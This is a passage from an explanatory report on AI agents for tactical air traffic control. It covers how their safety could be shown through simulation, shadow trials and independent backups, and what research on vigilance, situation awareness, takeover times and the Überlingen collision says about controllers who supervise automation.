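Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, is designed to add the caution that the assessors found missing. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes how it simulates each plan before acting on it. Every few seconds, it projects the traffic up to an hour ahead, including aircraft due to enter the sector within 15 minutes. It repeats the projection with different winds, with slow pilots and with a 15-minute loss of communication during which aircraft keep following their last instruction. When it finds a conflict, it tries a ranked list of standard solutions, such as moving both aircraft into parallel lanes or sending one of them lower. It then simulates the whole sector again to check whether the solution creates a new conflict.

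Mallard combines at most three such changes before it backtracks and tries others. If no combination works, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied altitudes and alerts a controller. On-demand supervision depends on this alert, but an agent that calls for help when its search fails may still miss cases that its simulation got wrong.

The design also depends on orderly conditions. Aircraft must follow fixed, GPS-guided routes, within lanes that extend 3.5 nautical miles to either side, and comply with their instructions, and there must be no severe weather or system failure. Outside these conditions, control would go back to people or to other tools. Kent and colleagues explained the agent's reasoning to controllers, who found it broadly familiar, and tested the agent on a few exercises with isolated conflicts. The agent resolved the conflicts without causing new ones, but the team has not yet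 run the full examination and gives no success rate.

Agents that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, can practise on far more traffic than any human trainee. Project Bluebird has developed some, but its 2025 examinations covered only Hawk and Falcon. According to Kent and colleagues, such agents tend to issue many tiny changes in heading and speed, which would overload pilots. One remedy is to combine these changes into a single instruction. Explaining or verifying what the agent has learned is harder, and researchers often simplify the traffic so that training works at all.

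Several projects in continental Europe aim to give advice rather than control traffic. JARVIS, a SESAR project led by Collins Aerospace, is developing digital assistants for pilots, controllers and airports. The controller's assistant recommends ways to resolve conflicts, corrects errors in flight plans and forecasts short-term traffic. The project aims for technology readiness level 4, which means validation in a laboratory, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. In CORDIS's *Increasing the trustworthiness of AI in aviation*, project coordinator Stefano Riverso stresses that the assistants work with humans and do not replace them.

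The French civil aviation university and Airbus Defence and Space began testing the assistant with a session on 3–7 March 2025.

ENAC (2025), as the university is known, reports that the participants were licensed en-route controllers with more than ten years' experience. They worked with a radar display and a tool that detects and resolves conflicts, while software simulated the pilots and the neighbouring sectors. In a later notice, ENAC (2025) called that session a dry run and dated the first real-time validation to 24–28 March. CORDIS's *Wyniki projektu*, the Polish edition of the project's results page, lists the validation report on the controller's assistant among the deliverables. Such a trial tests an expert and an assistant working together, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how well the assistant performs alone.

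Other projects address related tasks. Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, tested ASTRA with people in the loop. ASTRA predicts where en-route traffic will become unusually complex and proposes ways to thin it out, which could prevent some conflicts. The assistant in CORDIS's *Terminal Airspace Digital Assistant* uses machine learning on controllers' past work to recommend actions in the crowded airspace around large airports. Records of that work contain very few emergencies, so a system trained on them has little data on the situations in which controllers would most want help.

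### Three hundred million hours

Even if one of these agents passed every examination, it would be far from proven safe, because accidents in air traffic control are so rare that a short test provides almost no evidence about them.

To show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below one in 100 million hours, a system would need to run for about 300 million hours without an accident. This assumes that accidents happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n. London's en-route centre has between 5 and 15 sectors open at a time. With ten open day and night, it would take about 3,400 years to collect 300 million hours. A single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 million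 hours.

The same calculation applies to losses of separation. Falcon controlled traffic for an hour and a half without one, which only rules out a rate above two an hour at 95% confidence. Examination exercises are deliberately difficult, so an hour of them provides more evidence than an hour of ordinary traffic, but not millions of times more.

Applied to the invented values used earlier for on-demand supervision, the rule shows which parts of the safety claim a test could reach:

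| Claim to be shown | Hours needed without such an event | Time for one sector open day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Automation meets a situation it cannot handle less than once in 1,000 sector-hours | 3,000 | About 4 months |
| Dangerous situations that no defence stops stay below 3.45 per million sector-hours | About 870,000 | About 99 years |
| Accidents stay below one in 100 million sector-hours | 300 million | About 34,000 years |

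A provider could test the first claim in a few months. The second includes how controllers respond to calls and whether they notice silent failures, so those test hours must run in real time. All three calculations also assume that the system and its traffic stay the same. After a major software update, the earlier hours are weaker evidence, and the provider may have to start again.

A high average score can be misleading, even when it comes from a large test. In a sector with five conflicts an hour, an agent that resolves 99.9% of them still leaves one unresolved every 200 hours, which adds up to more than one a day across ten such sectors. The failures may also cluster. Suppose an agent resolves 99.9% of conflicts in good weather but only 90% during storms, and 2% of all conflicts occur during storms. Its overall score is still 99.7%, but two-thirds of its failures happen in storms, when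 several aircraft are likely to need help at once and the controller taking over has the least room to turn them.

### Simulation

Nobody can wait for 300 million hours, so the case for safety has to rest on other evidence. Simulation is the quickest source. BluebirdDT draws on records of more than 20 million flights and runs a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so 3,000 sector-hours take some 60 hours of computing. Researchers can repeat a difficult situation with small changes or add more traffic than would be allowed in any real sector.

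BluebirdDT's results are only as good as its model of how aircraft fly. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions for descending Boeing 737-800s with a week of real flights from July 2019. Their model's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. An error of that size lasting two minutes would still put an aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum. BluebirdDT allows for this by generating many plausible flights instead of a single best guess. Hawk and Falcon, however, were examined using a different flight model, which the team had tuned to imitate the college's simulator.

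Mallard's tests have a further weakness because Mallard plans with BluebirdDT, the same simulator its developers use to test it. If BluebirdDT makes aircraft climb too quickly, an unsafe plan can look safe to Mallard and then pass the test for the same reason. A second simulator, built by other people from other data, would provide a better test, but it would still contain only the kinds of trouble its builders had thought to include.

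### Running beside live traffic

In a shadow-mode trial, the system receives the same live data as the controllers and works out what it would do, but sends nothing to the aircraft. This tests the system on real data, including its gaps and oddities, without putting passengers at risk. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* describes tests of controller support tools in one shadow-mode trial, one fast-time simulation and several real-time simulations. Together, the tests showed better situation awareness and larger separation margins. The tools assisted human controllers, so the results do not show how the software would perform without them.

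Shadow running is good at exposing missed conflicts and false alarms, but much worse at showing whether the system's own instructions would have worked. If the agent would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the real traffic follows the controller. The agent is therefore never tested on traffic shaped by its own earlier decisions, and it makes each new decision in a sector that a human has kept in order. Controllers also resolve most conflicts early, so nobody can tell whether a conflict the agent missed would have become a loss of separation or whether the agent would have found it a minute later.

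BluebirdDT can partly avoid this problem by replaying live traffic up to the edge of a chosen sector and then simulating the aircraft inside, which follow the agent's instructions. The agent then has to deal with the results of those instructions, but only with simulated aircraft, and the replayed traffic outside the sector does not react to the agent's actions. In both arrangements, storms and radio failures occur only as often as they do in real operations, so a trial of a few months may include very few of them.

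### Independent checks

The best way to avoid the impractically long tests needed to measure very rare collisions is to add a backup built separately from the main system. Suppose an agent creates a dangerous conflict once in 1,000 hours, a backup like Erzberger's TSAFE misses one such conflict in 1,000, and one in 100 of those it misses ends in a collision. Multiplying these rates gives one collision in 100 million hours. Engineers could test each of the first two figures with a few thousand hours or cases.

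This multiplication, like the earlier formula, assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose that 1% of the agent's failures come from faulty surveillance data that also makes the backup miss the conflict. The backup then misses about 11 conflicts in 1,000 instead of one, and the collision rate rises elevenfold. Engineers have to look for such a shared weakness in the design, because it may never appear in a test of either layer alone.

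Outside assessors can look for these weaknesses, but their established methods suit AI poorly. *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, examines a standard method for assessing aircraft systems. The method relies on fault trees, the technique behind Erzberger's projected 90% cut in errors. Because fault trees are built from individual failures, they deal badly with human performance and with interactions that change from moment to moment. In the example of the climbing airliner, no component fails. The agent works as designed and the aircraft climbs normally for its weight, but the combination is dangerous.

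There is also no agreed standard for the simulators. Pepper and colleagues found no detailed published rules for machine-learning models or digital twins in air traffic management. It is unclear whether assessors should approve the agent and its simulator separately or as a pair. The project's assurance work covers how faithfully BluebirdDT reproduces traffic and leaves the safety of the agents for later work.

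### Gradual release

A provider could also start with aircraft in level flight in a quiet sector and extend the automation's work as its record grows. NATS (2026) describes a similarly cautious path for new controller tools, which go from rough prototypes to realistic simulation before any deployment. In 2026, it showed European colleagues the tools in service in its operations room, but presented Project Bluebird at its research laboratory.

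During a gradual release, losses of separation and late corrections are more useful measures of safety than accidents, because they happen often enough to count. Decades of experience suggest how often a human controller's mistake leads to something worse, but that rate may not apply to a machine, which may fail less often but more badly. The early hours also come from the easiest traffic, so they are weak evidence of how the system will perform in the next stage. There can be pressure to move on before there is enough evidence, as the FAA did with SMART.

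The last stage of introducing on-demand supervision is the hardest to justify from the record of earlier stages. A careful provider would begin with a controller watching every aircraft and correcting the automation's errors before they mattered. The resulting good record would depend on both the automation and the controller, but under on-demand supervision the controller would no longer be watching every aircraft.

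## What happens to a controller who has little to do but watch?

The earlier example of on-demand supervision used invented figures, including a 50% chance that the controller would catch a silent failure (r2 = 0.5). A real controller's chance depends partly on how long, quiet hours affect attention. This problem became clear in the Second World War, when well-motivated radar operators missed signals after working beyond a certain time, as *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) recounts. Air traffic researchers studied it in the 1970s and 1980s, when the FAA was planning automation that would have controllers mainly check a computer's decisions.

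### Less to do is not always less work

Workload is the demand a job makes on a person's mental capacity, so the number of instructions a controller gives pilots measures only part of it. Watching for something that seldom happens takes effort because she must keep comparing aircraft with no event to prompt her. If the job demands too little, she may become bored or drowsy. When the automation needs help after a long stretch of watching, her workload can jump for a few minutes from almost nothing to more than she would have in a busy sector, because she must work out what the traffic is doing while solving the problem.

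*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) lists boredom, brief workload peaks, lower job satisfaction and loss of skill among the well-documented effects of automating controllers' tasks one after another. The loss of skill develops over months and years.

Supervising also creates its own work. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods had controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through imagined incidents in a future system where aircraft largely kept themselves apart. The incidents included communication failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, and doing so added to their workload. If they waited, they had to take over partway through a situation that might be getting worse. They also had to judge whether the pilots were coping with a problem, which is harder than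 noticing the problem.

Dekker and Woods found the same difficulty in a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing. They did not know whether their actions would interfere with its corrections, so they often let faults grow.

Even so, controllers may feel that their workload is lighter when they only watch. In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) tested 16 working controllers from 12 American en-route centres. Each controlled simulated traffic in two half-hour runs and monitored it in two others, in which the aircraft crossed the sector without the controller's help. Every five minutes, the controllers rated their workload from 1 to 10. They rated it lower when monitoring, in both light and heavy traffic. Their ratings for monitoring stayed level through the half-hour,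 while those for active control rose gradually.

Half an hour is probably too short for boredom to build up. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched simulated radar for two hours. On a nine-point scale, their average boredom rose from 3.1 to 6.1 and their tiredness from 5.0 to 6.9, yet they said the task had needed only average effort. A low workload rating during a quiet shift is therefore weak evidence that a controller is still alert.

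### Two hours in front of a radar screen

The vigilance decrement is a decline in a person's ability to stay focused and detect signals as a watch goes on. Thackray and Touchstone (1982), in *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists*, looked for it in 16 controller instructors from the FAA's academy, who averaged more than ten years of field experience. Each instructor watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours and pressed a button whenever an altitude rose above 55,000 feet or fell below 15,000, which happened ten times every half-hour.

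The instructors responded more slowly in the last half-hour, so Thackray and Touchstone suggested that 90 minutes may be the longest that people can keep their attention steady on such a task. The slowdown was small, and the instructors missed almost no signals, whereas half of a comparison group of 16 students missed at least one. Experience seems to help people detect more signals, but it did not prevent the instructors from slowing down.

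In the same experiment, half the instructors corrected each wrong altitude themselves, while the others served as backups, acting only if the computer had not corrected it before a warning light went out. The backups tended to notice the signals more slowly, but with eight people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The computer always made the correction in time, so nobody had to take over.

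In *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1988), 48 students watched 16 aircraft on two routes for two kinds of signal. In the easier kind, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. In the harder kind, two aircraft on the same route reached the same altitude, which the students could detect only by comparing labels.

| Signal | Who watched | Time to detect it | Signals missed |
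|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude outside set limits (1982) | 16 controller instructors | Longer in the last half-hour | 2 of 640 |
| Altitude replaced by Xs (1988) | 48 students | About 9 seconds throughout | None |
| Two aircraft at the same height on one route (1988) | 48 students | 19.8 seconds in the first half-hour, 28.8 in the last | 4% in the first hour, 13% in the second |

In the 1988 experiment, detection declined only for the signal that required comparison. Finding conflicts also requires comparison, and real conflicts can be harder to see because one aircraft may still be climbing. However, the participants were students, and controllers would probably miss fewer conflicts.

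Thackray and Touchstone also checked videos of the students' faces to see where they were looking when they missed a pair. The video was clear enough to analyse for 40 of the 98 misses. In 39 of these, the student's eyes were open and scanning the screen for the whole 90 seconds that the pair could be detected, and in the other the student was looking away. The students' memory, decisions and hand movements did not decline, so the most likely cause was lapses of attention. An eye tracker could warn a supervisor that a controller has fallen asleep or turned away, but it would have flagged only one of these 40 misses.

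The number of aircraft also matters. In 1977, Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone found that detection slowed over time with 16 aircraft on the screen but not with four or eight, according to their abstract in FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*. This counts against using automation as a reason to give one person a larger area to watch. Erzberger's merger of three to five sectors would leave one person with far more than 16 aircraft to compare.

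Regular breaks would limit how long each controller spends watching, but failures would still be rare. The students in 1988 had a signal every 200 seconds on average, whereas the values invented earlier for the formula imply one silent failure in 20,000 sector-hours. A controller who watched one sector for four hours a day, 200 days a year, would meet one in about 25 years. For a failure she may see once in her career, r2 should be lower than the value near 0.9 that the students' detection rates suggest. The students knew that signals were coming and only had to detect them, but r2 also depends on the controller resolving the problem.

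### What the controller knows about the traffic

A controller can see every aircraft on her screen and still have a poor grasp of the traffic. Willems and Truitt quote a widely used definition of situation awareness by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a controller perceives that an airliner is at 33,000 feet and climbing, understands that its clearance to 37,000 feet takes it through the level of another flight, and projects that the two will meet in four minutes. A controller is out of the loop when she has lost this awareness, or her readiness to act, because the automation does the work.

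Willems and Truitt tested awareness by having an experimenter telephone the controller six times in each run. Each time, the experimenter asked a question about either the present, such as which of two aircraft was higher, or the near future, such as which would reach a certain point first. The controllers could look at the screen before answering, so the test measured how quickly they could find or work out the answer.

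In heavy traffic, monitoring controllers picked up the phone sooner than active controllers, presumably because they had more time. But they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as in any of the other three conditions. Active controllers answered these questions equally fast in light and heavy traffic. There was no reliable difference for questions about the future.

At the end of each run, the controllers had to match the labels to the aircraft on the screen. They matched more correctly after controlling the traffic than after monitoring it, yet they rated their own awareness about equally good in both roles. A rule that relied on controllers to notice they were losing track and ask for a more active role would therefore be unsafe, because many would not notice.

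Willems and Truitt also recorded eye movements, which were less informative. General measures, such as the number of glances, hardly differed between monitoring and controlling. In heavy traffic, controllers looked from one object to another in a more predictable order when monitoring. The researchers contradict themselves on which role made controllers look longer at each aircraft, so that measure is weak evidence.

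The monitoring runs may also exaggerate the loss of awareness. The controllers were given deliberately vague instructions and watched recorded traffic that another controller had already kept apart. They had little reason to plan ahead, since the aircraft would not follow their plans. A controller who is responsible for the traffic and can override the automation would have more reason to stay involved. But the loss appeared within half an hour, and a working day is much longer.

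Two studies tested how well controllers detect conflicts when pilots are responsible for separation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) had controllers either actively control or only monitor the same simulated traffic, at moderate and high density. Both monitoring and high density made them worse at detecting conflicts. Galster, Duley and colleagues (2001) likewise found that in crowded airspace, controllers had trouble detecting conflicts and noticing when aircraft had moved to avoid one another. In these experiments, pilots chose their own manoeuvres, which controllers often cannot predict. Ground-based automation could show controllers each planned turn in advance, which should make monitoring somewhat easier.

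Other evidence suggests that controllers can give up some activity safely. The psychologist David Hopkin argued that taking an active part helps controllers remember and understand the traffic, and memory experiments show that people recall what they have produced themselves better than what others have given them. But Willems and Truitt cite several studies in which controllers did as well or better without paper flight strips, on which they normally note each flight's details and clearances. The controllers in these studies still decided what each aircraft should do. Removing clerical work may do no harm in that case, but on-demand supervision removes the decisions as well.

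### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 experiment tested what happens when a warning system misses something. Half of the 40 students had software that announced when two aircraft on the same route were at the same height. These students had been told that the software would miss some cases, and it missed two for each of them, one early in the session and one near the end. The other half searched for all the pairs without the software.

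The students with the software took 28.2 seconds to find the first missed pair, while those without it found the same pair in 14.1 seconds. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots get 3.8 nautical miles closer in those extra 14 seconds. By the end of the session, the two groups were almost equally slow, at 26.0 and 23.9 seconds. They found almost the same share of these pairs, 87.5% with the software and 90% without it. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the experiment did not support their prediction that computer help would make people less alert.

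After the software announced a pair, students located it in about 6.6 seconds, and they did not slow down over the two hours. Without an announcement, the average search took 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 in the second. The software also failed unusually often, and a student who has been warned to expect failures may search harder than a controller whose software has worked for years. In a 2005 study of working controllers, Metzger and Parasuraman found that they detected a particular conflict better without help than when a usually helpful detection aid had missed it.

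Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose routes for a car with advice from a computer, at several levels of automation, and studied how they recovered when the computer failed. Those who had been working with full automation were slower to make decisions by themselves. They still perceived the basic facts but understood them less well. People who had kept part of the decision did better. The pattern probably carries over to air traffic control, since a controller on call may be able to read every label and still not know why the automation turned an aircraft. The size of the delay does not carry over, because the task was different.

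Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of 18 experiments to look for this pattern. They ranked automation by how much of a task it takes over, from collecting and analysing information to also choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was clearest once the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

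In air traffic control, software that only flags conflicts is on the safer side of that line. Software that proposes a turn begins to cross it, even if a controller decides whether to issue the turn. Continuous monitoring and on-demand supervision are both well past it, because in both the automation chooses the turn and sends it to the aircraft.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that this trade-off holds in complex professional work. They tested trained operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator with different degrees of automation and did not find it. Professionals know their system deeply, work in teams and use displays designed for the job, all of which may help them stay involved. Many laboratory experiments instead use simple tasks and people with little training. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the trade-off. The disputed prediction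 is about what happens when automation fails, and a study can find no difference between designs if its failures do not make people take over the automated work.

Air traffic controllers resemble the nuclear operators in their training, which is a good reason not to assume the laboratory effects would be the same size for them. But many plant faults develop slowly enough for a crew to consult its procedures, while a controller may have only a few minutes to separate two airliners on crossing tracks. Nuclear crews also stay in the control room with the plant's displays in front of them. Jamieson and Skraaning's result is therefore more encouraging for experienced controllers who monitor continuously than for those who have been doing something else.

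The evidence from air traffic control supports a middle position. Willems and Truitt found a clear loss of awareness in professional controllers, but only in heavy traffic, and they did not test whether the controllers could recover from a failure. Thackray and Touchstone tested failures in 1989 and found a delay early in the watch, but no lasting disadvantage. The 2005 study is more relevant because it combined working controllers with an aid that failed. But its participants were still watching the traffic and detecting conflicts, so it does not show how an absent controller would cope with a whole sector.

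### Watching all day or waiting for a call

*Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) distinguishes people by their position relative to the control loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A controller who makes the decisions and uses software as a tool is inside the loop. A controller who supervises the automation's work is over the loop, and she may be outside it when the system performs tasks by itself. Continuous monitoring is meant to keep her over the loop, but boredom can move her outside it even while she is looking at the screen. On-demand supervision deliberately puts her outside the loop until she is called.

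Continuous monitoring and on-call supervision need different abilities. A continuous monitor has to stay alert when nothing is happening and notice a silent failure herself. If she succeeds, she already knows roughly where the aircraft are and what instructions the automation has recently sent them. A controller on call is spared the long watch and can do other useful work, which may keep her more alert. If the system describes the problem correctly, she does not have to find it either. The 6.6-second searches suggest that people can find two named aircraft quickly even after two hours.

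A controller on call has to do more than find the aircraft. The students were already watching a simple display when the announcement came, whereas she may have been thinking about something else. She knows almost nothing about the other flights in the sector, any of which could be in the way of the turn she wants to give. If she was handling another sector, she also has to stop or hand over that work, and she may confuse the two traffic situations.

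Willems and Truitt's eye-movement data hint at what happens when a controller starts working a sector. Each run began with traffic already in the sector and a briefing like the one controllers receive when they relieve a colleague. Even after this briefing, the controllers made more and shorter glances during the first five minutes than they did later. Willems and Truitt suggest that the controllers were still building their picture of the traffic, although the briefing may also have reduced what they needed to read from the screen. The data don't show how long a controller needs to take over a sector.

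Taking over at a normal shift change is also easier than taking over in an emergency. The departing controller can choose a quiet moment, explain what she has agreed with pilots and stay until her colleague is ready. An automated system alerts a controller when it is running out of options, which may be during the worst traffic of the day.

The table uses the earlier formula to show how these differences could affect safety. It keeps the earlier values of f, d and s (0.001, 0.95 and 0.9) and changes only the controller's chance of recovery, after a call (r1) and without one (r2). All of these values are invented.

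| Controller | r1 | r2 | Dangerous situations that no defence stops, per million sector-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert monitor who catches most silent failures | 0.99 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Monitor whose attention has declined | 0.97 | 0.5 | 5.35 |
| Controller on call, busy elsewhere | 0.95 | 0.1 | 9.25 |

With these values, the on-call design carries more than six times the risk of an alert monitor but less than twice the risk of an inattentive one. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how alert a monitor can stay through months of quiet work. Assuming perfect attention would make continuous monitoring look too safe, but assuming that monitors notice nothing would be equally wrong, because the students still found most of the difficult pairs after two hours.

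Using the better monitor in this example means paying someone to watch each sector all day, and much of the financial appeal of on-demand supervision comes from removing that requirement. CANSO's *Monitoring* (2022), from the trade body for air traffic service providers, asks whether pushing people into a monitoring role is the right direction. It notes that controllers build their awareness from relatively raw data and keep the system working when something unforeseen happens. Some designs try to preserve these abilities by leaving controllers part of the active work.

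A provider that chooses on-demand supervision must plan for a controller who starts with no picture of the traffic. Telling her to monitor the screen while doing other work would not solve this, because that work would distract her and she might overestimate how well she knew the traffic.

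## How long does a takeover need, and how long does the traffic allow?

A controller on call has to build a picture of the traffic before she can choose an instruction, transmit it and check the readback. Takeover time ends with an effective instruction, but the time available must also be long enough for the pilots to respond and the aircraft to turn or change height.

### How quickly two airliners close

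Two airliners flying straight at each other, each at 480 knots, close at 16 nautical miles a minute. They breach a 5-mile separation minimum in about 56 seconds from 20 miles apart, and in 2 minutes from 37 miles. If their tracks cross at a right angle and both are due at the crossing point at the same moment, they close at 11.3 miles a minute. They then breach the minimum in about 80 seconds from 20 miles apart, and in about 2 minutes 50 seconds from 37 miles.

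If both aircraft are at the same height, the controller can restore separation by sending one 1,000 feet lower. The descent takes a minute at an ordinary 1,000 feet a minute, and the pilots may need 15 seconds to begin it, so the instruction has to go out at least 75 seconds before the breach. The table shows how far apart the aircraft must be when the call comes.

| Takeover time | Warning needed | Distance apart, head-on | Distance apart, crossing at 90 degrees |
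|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 min 45 s | 33 miles | 25 miles |
| 1 minute | 2 min 15 s | 41 miles | 30 miles |
| 2 minutes | 3 min 15 s | 57 miles | 42 miles |
| 3 minutes | 4 min 15 s | 73 miles | 53 miles |
| 5 minutes | 6 min 15 s | 105 miles | 76 miles |

If the controller turns to the screen only when the short-term conflict alert goes off, its two minutes of warning leave her at most 45 seconds for everything up to and including the instruction. A descent at 2,000 feet a minute would give her another half-minute.

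Delay also means a larger correction. In the earlier example, two crossing aircraft would pass 2.8 miles apart if nobody acted. Ten minutes before the crossing, the later aircraft can restore the 5-mile minimum with a turn of about 2 degrees. The turn needed rises to about 4 degrees at five minutes, 10 degrees at two minutes and 18 degrees at one minute. These figures leave out the time an aircraft takes to turn, so the last ones are too low. A 2-degree turn hardly affects other flights, but a large turn or a fast descent may send the aircraft towards a third flight that the controller has not yet noticed.

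### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident bureau (BFU), reconstructs the events second by second. The accident did not involve AI, and a human controller was responsible for separating the aircraft. It shows what can happen when a controller intervenes late, with some of his alerts missing, while an onboard computer gives a crew the opposite advice.

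The control centre in Zurich was responsible for that airspace. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest in a lounge, a usual practice on quiet nights that management had tolerated for years. The other was working at two adjacent workstations, each with its own radio frequency. Technical work had put the radar in a fallback mode, which raised the minimum horizontal separation to 7 miles and removed the visual conflict alert. The controller remembered the higher minimum but did not know that the alert was gone. The main telephone system was off for part of the time and its backup was faulty, so he was also distracted by failed attempts to call Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed Airbus.

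| Time (UTC) | Event | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 21:30:11 | The Tu-154 calls Zurich at 36,000 feet, the height the 757 reached 21 seconds earlier. They are 64 miles apart. | 5 min 21 s |
| About 21:33:00 | The visual alert would have appeared in Zurich if it had been available. | About 2 min 30 s |
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert warns the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe. | 2 min 8 s |
| 21:33:49 | The last moment at which an instruction for an ordinary descent would preserve separation. | 1 min 43 s |
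| 21:34:42 | The onboard systems warn both crews of traffic. | 50 s |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tu-154 to descend. | 43 s |
| 21:34:56 | The onboard systems tell the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend. The aircraft lose separation. | 36 s |
| 21:35:00 | An audible alert goes off in Zurich, but nobody hears it. | 32 s |
| 21:35:19 | The 757 crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it. | 13 s |
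| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. | 0 |

For more than three and a half minutes after the Tu-154 called, one routine instruction would have kept the aircraft apart. The controller didn't notice the conflict when the crew called, and then he was busy with the Airbus. He could have seen the conflict only on the radar, because both aircraft had clearance to fly more direct routes than his paper strips showed.

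The BFU concluded that the visual alert would have given the working controller, who was already at the screens, ample time. By its timeline, the alert would have come about 47 seconds before the last moment for an ordinary descent. That would have been very little time for his colleague in the lounge, who was effectively on call. The lounge was out of earshot, so someone had to telephone him. The working controller didn't, because he believed he could handle three aircraft alone. By the time he understood how serious the telephone problem was, it was too late to get help.

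The controllers in Karlsruhe had a working alert, but the rules did not allow them to instruct another centre's traffic without first coordinating with the controller responsible for it. Starting 12 seconds after the alert, they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich and got either a busy signal or no answer.

When the controller did act, his instruction conflicted with the onboard collision-avoidance system, the last safeguard. The Tu-154 crew began to descend just as he finished speaking, and at the same moment their system issued a command to climb. The crew kept descending. Seven seconds later, the controller repeated the instruction and told them the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, when it was at ten o'clock, on their left. He then saw the Tu-154 descending, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus. Meanwhile, the 757 was also descending, following a command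 from its own system. The controller's radar did not clearly show this until an update eight seconds before the collision.

The BFU believes the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if the onboard systems had not reacted. It also assumes that the Tu-154 crew would have obeyed their onboard system if the controller had not already told them to descend. Either defence would probably have worked alone. The earlier formula for residual risk treats the safety net's chance of success (s) as independent of what the controller does, but at Überlingen the controller's late intervention made the safety net less likely to work.

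The bureau found that the rules then in force for responding to onboard advice were incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilots now give the onboard instruction priority, so a repeat is less likely. But a controller who takes over in the last minute may still not know what the onboard systems have advised. In 2002, the controller had to rely on a radio report from the crew, because the automatic link that could send this advice to the ground was not in use. *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) follows the events from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. This is a useful way to study any late takeover, since the people involved may be acting on different information.

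### How long each step takes

*A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* distinguishes between the controller's reaction time (from detecting a conflict to issuing an instruction) and the pilot's delay in starting the manoeuvre. It measures the time to complete the manoeuvre from the instruction, so that figure includes the pilot's delay. A takeover mainly lengthens the controller's reaction time. Some steps in that reaction have been timed, but none of the measurements involved a controller called away from other work.

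| Step | Measured time | Who or what was measured |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the call | 12 seconds from the alert to the first attempt to telephone | Karlsruhe controllers at their screens |
| Find the aircraft | About 6.6 seconds | Students whom software had told which pair to look for |
| Rebuild the picture | Shorter, more frequent glances during the first 5 minutes | Controllers who had just had a briefing |
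| Learn what the automation has done | Not timed separately | – |
| Choose an action | Not timed separately | – |
| Transmit the instruction | Just under 8 seconds | The Zurich controller's first instruction |
| Hear the readback begin | Average of 0.6 or 3.3 seconds, depending on the study | American pilots |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | About 14 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute | The 757, responding to its onboard system |

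The timed steps before the aircraft responds add up to about half a minute. This figure is rough because the times come from different people and situations, and it is a minimum because all of those people were already watching a screen. Whether a takeover lasts one minute or several will depend on how long the controller takes to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic, learn what the automation has done and choose an action.

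Suppose the automation has just instructed an aircraft at 33,000 feet to climb to 35,000, but the aircraft still looks level on the radar. A controller who takes over at that moment may send another aircraft to 34,000 feet to avoid it, into the path of the climb. To prevent this, she needs a list of recent instructions, including those the aircraft have not yet visibly followed. Checking the list adds to the takeover time.

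The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists four weaknesses of controllers that bear on these steps: they are poor at detecting rare, unexpected events, they tend to see what they expect, and they have trouble projecting complex flight paths and holding information in memory. But they can be very good at solving problems when the information is accurate and remains visible. Keeping the conflict and the latest instructions on the screen when a controller is called in should therefore save more time than giving a spoken summary.

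Ordinary handovers between controllers are only a loose guide to takeover time, because they are less urgent. The Zurich handover on the night of the collision was unhurried but still omitted important information. The departing supervisor mentioned the technical work only in general terms, and neither night controller had read the written notices. An automated briefing could also leave out a fact the controller needed if its designers did not foresee that need.

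Pilots add a delay that the controller cannot shorten. The German Aerospace Center's *Analysis and Prediction of Pilot Response Time to Air Traffic Control Clearances* found this delay hard to predict accurately with machine learning. In another set of recordings, one response took 22 seconds. If the pilots need 22 seconds instead of the 15 assumed above, a controller brought to the screen by the short-term conflict alert has 38 seconds instead of 45.

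### What happens when automation fails in experiments

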